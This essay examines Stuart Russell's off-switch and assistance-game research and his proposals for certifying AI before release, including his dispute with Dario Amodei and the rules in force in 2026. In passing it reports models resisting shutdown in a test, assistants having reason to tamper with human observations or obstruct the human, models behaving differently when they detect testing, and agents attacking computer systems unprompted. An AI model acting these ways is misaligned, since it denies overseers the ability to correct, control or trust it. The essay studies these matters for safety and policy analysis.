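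Thorstad also discusses a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen LLMs maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of cases. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team then explained to three leading models how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. Unclear instructions probably explain much of the original result. Nobody had trained these models in an assistance game, so the test is more relevant to Russell's diagnosis than to his remedy.

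### When the machine knows more than the human

In the original game the human knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, dropped this assumption. In their example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system she runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely:

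| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Human runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Human runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs the older code without asking, since that can do little harm, and asks only about the newer code. So even a perfectly rational human with a perfectly loyal assistant can be better off if the assistant sometimes acts without asking.

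If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could choose correctly every time and average 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when either side can report everything it sees, the other can safely make all the decisions. But they also found cases in which giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, made the assistant defer less. They cite a further finding, developed in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), that an assistant may have reason to tamper with what the human observes.

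Agrawal and colleagues show that machines that would each defer when acting alone may not defer when acting alongside one another. They still defer if the total utility is the sum of the utilities of their actions, but not in several cases where the actions interact.

### A test in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only assistance games with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals (*AssistanceZero*, 2025). In a Minecraft-like world, a human player builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see and has to work out from what the player does. Both gain a point whenever either of them places or removes a block correctly, and lose one whenever either does so incorrectly.

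A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One part of its neural network predicts the finished house, another predicts the human's next move, and a search procedure uses both predictions to plan. With a simulated human, the assistant built about 26 percent of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built 3 percent.

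Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work outside toy problems and that a machine can learn to treat correction as information, but it is weaker evidence about control. The assistant had no off switch, and its prior over goals was about right because the researchers could draw those goals from a collection of houses. Nobody has such a collection for human preferences in general. The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and warned that this could give it a reason to stop the human from building.

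Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train an LLM this way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and less reason to fool the user. But it would be trained to meet the judge's standard of success, which could be incomplete, like any other objective.

### Preferences that change or conflict

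The original game treats θ as fixed, but people's preferences change, and a machine may be able to change them, as Russell accuses social media of doing. A machine that can make Alice like the hotel does not need to find out whether she likes it now. Neth notes that an off switch does not solve this, since Alice may no longer want to use it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to vary from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before play begins. The paper proves that learning to assist has fundamental limits when the sequence can adapt during play.

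Conflicts between people are even harder to handle. Suppose an action is worth +10 to one person and −20 to another. The first would let the machine go ahead and the second would stop it, so the outcome depends on who holds the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left cases where several people have competing objectives to later work. Their proof doesn't include a rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss, which a machine serving all of them would need.

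### What "provably" covers

Russell calls a machine "provably beneficial" if one can show, under stated assumptions, that people are better off with it. In the off-switch theorem, a small example, a machine that defers to a rational human has an average value to her of at least 0, which is the value she would get if it did nothing.

The guarantee covers a machine that maximises one person's expected utility, has sound beliefs about what she might want, and loses nothing by asking her. She must also know enough to recognise a bad action, and she must reliably stop it. Neth describes a dilemma in which strong assumptions allow interesting proofs but may not fit real machines, while weak ones fit more machines but prove little. This is a problem for Russell because people most need an off switch when a machine's beliefs are badly wrong, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

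The proof also assumes that the machine already has the right aim, and gives no method for training one that does. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to give a machine that aim. In their 2022 exchange, Russell accepted that this was fair for systems based on deep learning, but thought that future AI might combine deep learning with parts that engineers can program directly. The leading models of 2026 are still built with deep learning.

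## What rules did Russell ask for, and could developers meet them?

In 2023 Russell's own design was far from ready to be a product, so he also wanted governments to restrict the systems that companies were already selling. He argued that a developer should have to show that a system is robust and predictable and poses no undue risk to society before releasing it. He added that developers should not deploy systems whose internal workings they do not understand.

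The first demand resembles a standard that governments had already endorsed. Under the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" and should not pose unreasonable safety risks. The United States and 41 other countries adopted these principles in 2019, but they are not binding and do not specify who must show what before a system is released. Russell wanted to make the principles a condition for putting a product on the market.

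### The pause letter

Three days before the lecture, Russell argued in *The Guardian* that governments must step in if big technology companies refuse to see the risks, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI has much to offer humanity* (2023). He also explained why researchers were signing *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a Future of Life Institute open letter that he had signed. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols.

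Some critics thought the letter called for a ban on AI research. Russell told the World Economic Forum a few weeks later that its purpose was to let regulation catch up with the technology. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* acknowledged that the necessary measures would undoubtedly take longer than six months, and said the organisers hoped to build political will. No leading lab announced a pause.

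Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, later objected that the labs would have had no good use for the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compared studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about safety research, but legislators did not need stronger models to write a law.

### Reactors, aircraft and medicines

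When companies told Russell how hard it was to stop an LLM from misbehaving, he replied that nobody would accept that excuse from a nuclear plant operator who found it difficult to keep the reactor from exploding. In the World Economic Forum interview, he also rejected relying on lawsuits after the harm, arguing that the police fine people for speeding rather than waiting until they kill someone.

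Russell thought regulation would also protect the AI industry. He said the number of new nuclear plants per year fell about tenfold after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. The accident can't explain the whole drop, because construction starts had already peaked in the mid-1970s, but it did lead several countries to give up nuclear power.

His demand that developers understand what they deploy goes further than these comparisons. Regulators approve medicines mainly on the results of clinical trials, and doctors used general anaesthetics for well over a century without knowing how they worked. Trial results are convincing because a drug acts the same way outside the trial as inside it. LLMs sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which is a reason to ask AI developers for more than test results.

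Aviation is also an awkward model because its regulators learned much of what they know from crashes. Russell thinks that people who lose control of AI will not get it back, so AI regulators would have to get the rules right without that experience.

They would also depend on the companies for expertise, and a certificate means little if the regulator can't check the evidence behind it. According to a summary on the website Stellar Moments, Russell used the Boeing 737 Max as a warning in a January 2026 webinar. He said that Boeing had bypassed certification to rush the aircraft to market, and that two crashes killed 346 people and led to costs of about $80 billion. In fact the American regulator certified the aircraft, but it had left much of the assessment to Boeing's employees.

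### What Russell would accept as evidence

Russell told CNN in May 2023 that there was no way to show that LLMs and their descendants are safe. Forcing companies to be open about their models would not help, he said, because they could publish a trillion parameters and still not understand how the model works. In his July 2024 talk, Russell argued that researchers should stop treating AI like an alien spaceship that has landed and that they must somehow make safe. He wanted engineers to build systems that are safe by design, and described several ways to do this.

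One is well-founded AI, which engineers build from parts they understand, combined in ways they understand. A medical program of this kind might contain an explicit probability for each disease and for each symptom that the disease causes. An engineer can inspect every number and work out what happens if one is wrong. But deep learning displaced methods like this in speech recognition, vision and translation because it performed better.

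A formal oracle is more restricted. It only chooses the next valid step in a mathematical argument, so it can only reach conclusions that follow from what people have put in. Russell thought such systems would be reasonably easy to prove safe and still very valuable. Programs such as Lean already do part of this by checking every step of a proof, so the AI that wrote the proof need not be trustworthy. But a proof about a new medicine is only as reliable as the description of the human body it starts from. An oracle that cannot lie would also give truthful answers to someone designing a poison.

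Neither of these helps a regulator who must decide about an LLM, so Russell proposed red lines, which are clearly defined behaviours that a developer must show its system will not exhibit. In his December 2023 statement to the Senate, he conceded that "safe" is too general and ill-defined to be a legal requirement. He therefore listed behaviours that almost anyone would call unacceptable: a system copying itself or breaking into other computers, divulging classified information, and defaming real people. In 2024 he added advising terrorists on biological weapons. He called the red lines necessary but not sufficient for safety, because a system that stays behind them can still do harm. He hoped the rule would also push companies into research on making AI predictable.

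Under Russell's proposed rules, a system that crossed a line would have to come off the market at once. For models that anyone can download, that means every copy, so he wanted each copy to register itself and carry code that lets a regulator shut it down. But he also says in the same statement that safeguards are trivially easy to remove from downloadable models, so users could remove the shutdown code too.

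Russell proposed enforcing rules through hardware. Computers now run almost any software they receive. He would change this with proof-carrying code, a technique that George Necula and Peter Lee developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A programmer attaches a proof that the program obeys a stated rule, such as never reading another program's memory. The computer checks the proof and runs the program only if it passes. Finding a proof can take great effort, but checking one is quick and doesn't require trusting the programmer. Russell also suggested designing approved software not to run on chips that don't check proofs, so that everyone would have a reason to switch to chips that do.

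### Can anyone prove such things about a neural network?

Researchers can prove that small neural networks meet some requirements. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford did this for networks that advise drones on how to avoid collisions, covering every input in a given range. Each network had 300 artificial neurons. A leading LLM has billions of parameters or more, and nobody has proved anything comparable about one.

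Defining the red lines is perhaps a bigger obstacle than size. A proof needs an exact statement of what must be proved, which is easy to write for a required distance between two aircraft. Defamation is harder to specify because it depends on whether a claim is false and what it does to someone's reputation. Dangerous information about a virus is also hard to specify, since the same paragraph might help a terrorist or a medical student. No one can prove that a system obeys these red lines until someone defines them far more precisely than the law does now.

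Proving that a model cannot copy itself is more promising, because the proof can be about the software the model runs on instead of the model. In 2009, Australian researchers finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves exactly as specified. Software of this kind can keep one program from reaching another's files. A developer could in principle prove that a model running on it has no access to its own parameters, without understanding the model. But this works only while the model is confined to that software, and customers increasingly pay for models that can use the internet.

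Regulators have neither proof nor the good measurements they could accept instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a proposed American framework, points out that experts have no agreed method of evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. There is also no established profession of certified assessors. Under the framework, a government centre would develop the methods later with the companies it would measure.

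Russell does not dispute that LLMs would fail his test. In the 2024 talk he answered the complaint with an invented history of flight. After the Wright brothers, investors lose interest in engines and invest in breeding larger and larger birds until the birds can carry passengers. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because in every test they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. The breeders then persuade Congress to abolish the regulation. Russell meant that if AI companies can't make confident statements about the safety of their products, it is because of the technology they chose, and the public doesn't have to accept the risk for that reason.

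The analogy is a reply to the complaint that the rule is unfair, but it helps less in judging what people would lose under the rule. The bird breeders had an alternative, since the aeroplane already flew, but Russell admitted in the same talk that he could not yet offer people a replacement for ChatGPT. He had told CNN that by some estimates fewer than 100 people in the world were working on the alternative. A strict version of his rule would therefore take leading LLMs off the market for an unknown number of years, and people would lose whatever good they do. Whether that is worth it depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and he and Amodei disagree about how to reduce that risk.

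### The dispute with Amodei

In June 2026, Amodei, the head of one of the largest AI companies, used Russell's comparison. He wrote that AI regulation should be modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, and that the government should block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards.

They disagreed publicly in September over *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that summer without being asked to. He proposed that companies slow down without stopping. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as employees, and companies in democracies to adopt common standards and speed limits. The next step would be to try to reach an agreement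 with authoritarian states.

*Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* ("Don't slow down, certify"), a 2026 article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that Russell replied to Amodei in *The Guardian*. Amodei had compared his plan to the safety car in Formula 1, which slows the drivers without ending the race. Russell thought this was backwards, because a new aircraft enters service when it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He compared pacing to a Boeing that releases a new aircraft every year and hopes there will be enough time to finish the tests.

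This is somewhat unfair to Amodei, who also wanted outside evaluators to confirm that companies had taken enough time. Russell himself noted that his red lines overlap with Amodei's written proposal that models that reach a certain level of capability should need certificates showing they meet set criteria.

Developers may still be far from meeting Russell's standard. He wanted the risk of losing control of superintelligent AI to be about 1 in 100 million per year, and complained that some company heads put it at 1 in 10 or 1 in 5. Those estimates are at least ten million times higher than his target. They may not cover the same period, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

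No amount of testing could establish a risk that low. If a system runs for *n* years without a failure, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 100 million would therefore take 300 million years of faultless operation. Aircraft engineers reach comparable figures by calculation. If two safeguards each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a year, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million, as long as the failures are independent. With an intelligent system they might not be, because whatever gets it past one safeguard may get it past the other. Russell's number therefore makes sense only for systems that engineers understand well enough to calculate their risk, so meeting it depends on well-founded AI.

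Amodei expects to make AI safe by studying existing models, which he calls an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, an extra year or two would help a great deal. On Russell's view, researchers would use that time to understand the models better but would still be unable to certify them.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). Russell's objection applies to a waiting period of any length, because it ends on a set date whether or not the model has passed any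 test. The testing provisions come closer to what he asked for.

### Rivals abroad and incumbents at home

Many people object that if one country restricts its companies, another will win the race. When Russell heard this argument in 2023, phrased as "but China", he replied that China had just announced strict rules requiring truthful output, which some people read as a ban on LLMs. His reply was soon outdated, because the final rules, published that July, required companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and Chinese companies kept releasing LLMs.

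Russell had a better reply in his December statement, where he argued that every state has an interest in keeping AI under human control, whatever its rivals do. The Trajectory's *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, a podcast on which he appeared, describes his view that the present race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. But whether it is one depends on how dangerous each side thinks racing is. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 5 to a country, winning the race is worth 10, and losing control of the AI is worth −100. If the chance of losing control is *p*, racing against a restrained rival is worth 10 − 110*p* on average, which is better than restraint only if *p* is below about 4.5 percent. A government that believed the figures Russell attributes to company heads would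 not want to race if its rival held back, though it would still want to check that the rival was holding back.

Scientists have tried to build that shared belief. In October 2023 Russell convened a meeting in England with Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reports that the participants jointly called for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks. Amodei is less hopeful, and opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warnings seriously but does not want them used as an excuse to escalate the rivalry with Beijing or entrench American labs.

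Very different people share the second of these worries. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but asks why the company currently winning should design it.

Exempting small companies meets part of the objection. The duties in the framework Anthropic published in June apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. But large companies could still write standards that their own products already meet. Russell's proposal is less open to this suspicion than Amodei's, because large companies could not meet it either. They would lose their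 current products, and a newcomer with a provably safe design would have the market to itself.

### The rules in December 2026

No government has adopted Russell's rule. The European Union's AI Act is the closest in form. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to assess them against the Act's requirements before sale. Providers usually do this themselves. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Under separate rules in the Act, developers of the largest general-purpose models must evaluate and reduce serious risks, but they do not need a regulator's approval before release.

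| Measure | Binding? | What it asks of developers | Proof of safety before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 and August 2028 | Assess the system against set requirements before sale | No |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Yes | Evaluate and reduce serious risks | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about incidents | No |
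| US executive order, June 2026 | No | Share models with the government a month before release | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | No |
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Not law | Risk assessments, outside testing, waiting periods | No, but the government could block risky training |

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States and China did not sign it.

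The American measures rely on companies' goodwill. President Trump's order of 2 June encouraged companies to let the government examine models before release but did not make testing mandatory (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In late September six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

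Russell had rejected that approach in 2023, when he said that a voluntary code was no good wherever people could make money by breaking it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. But on 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).
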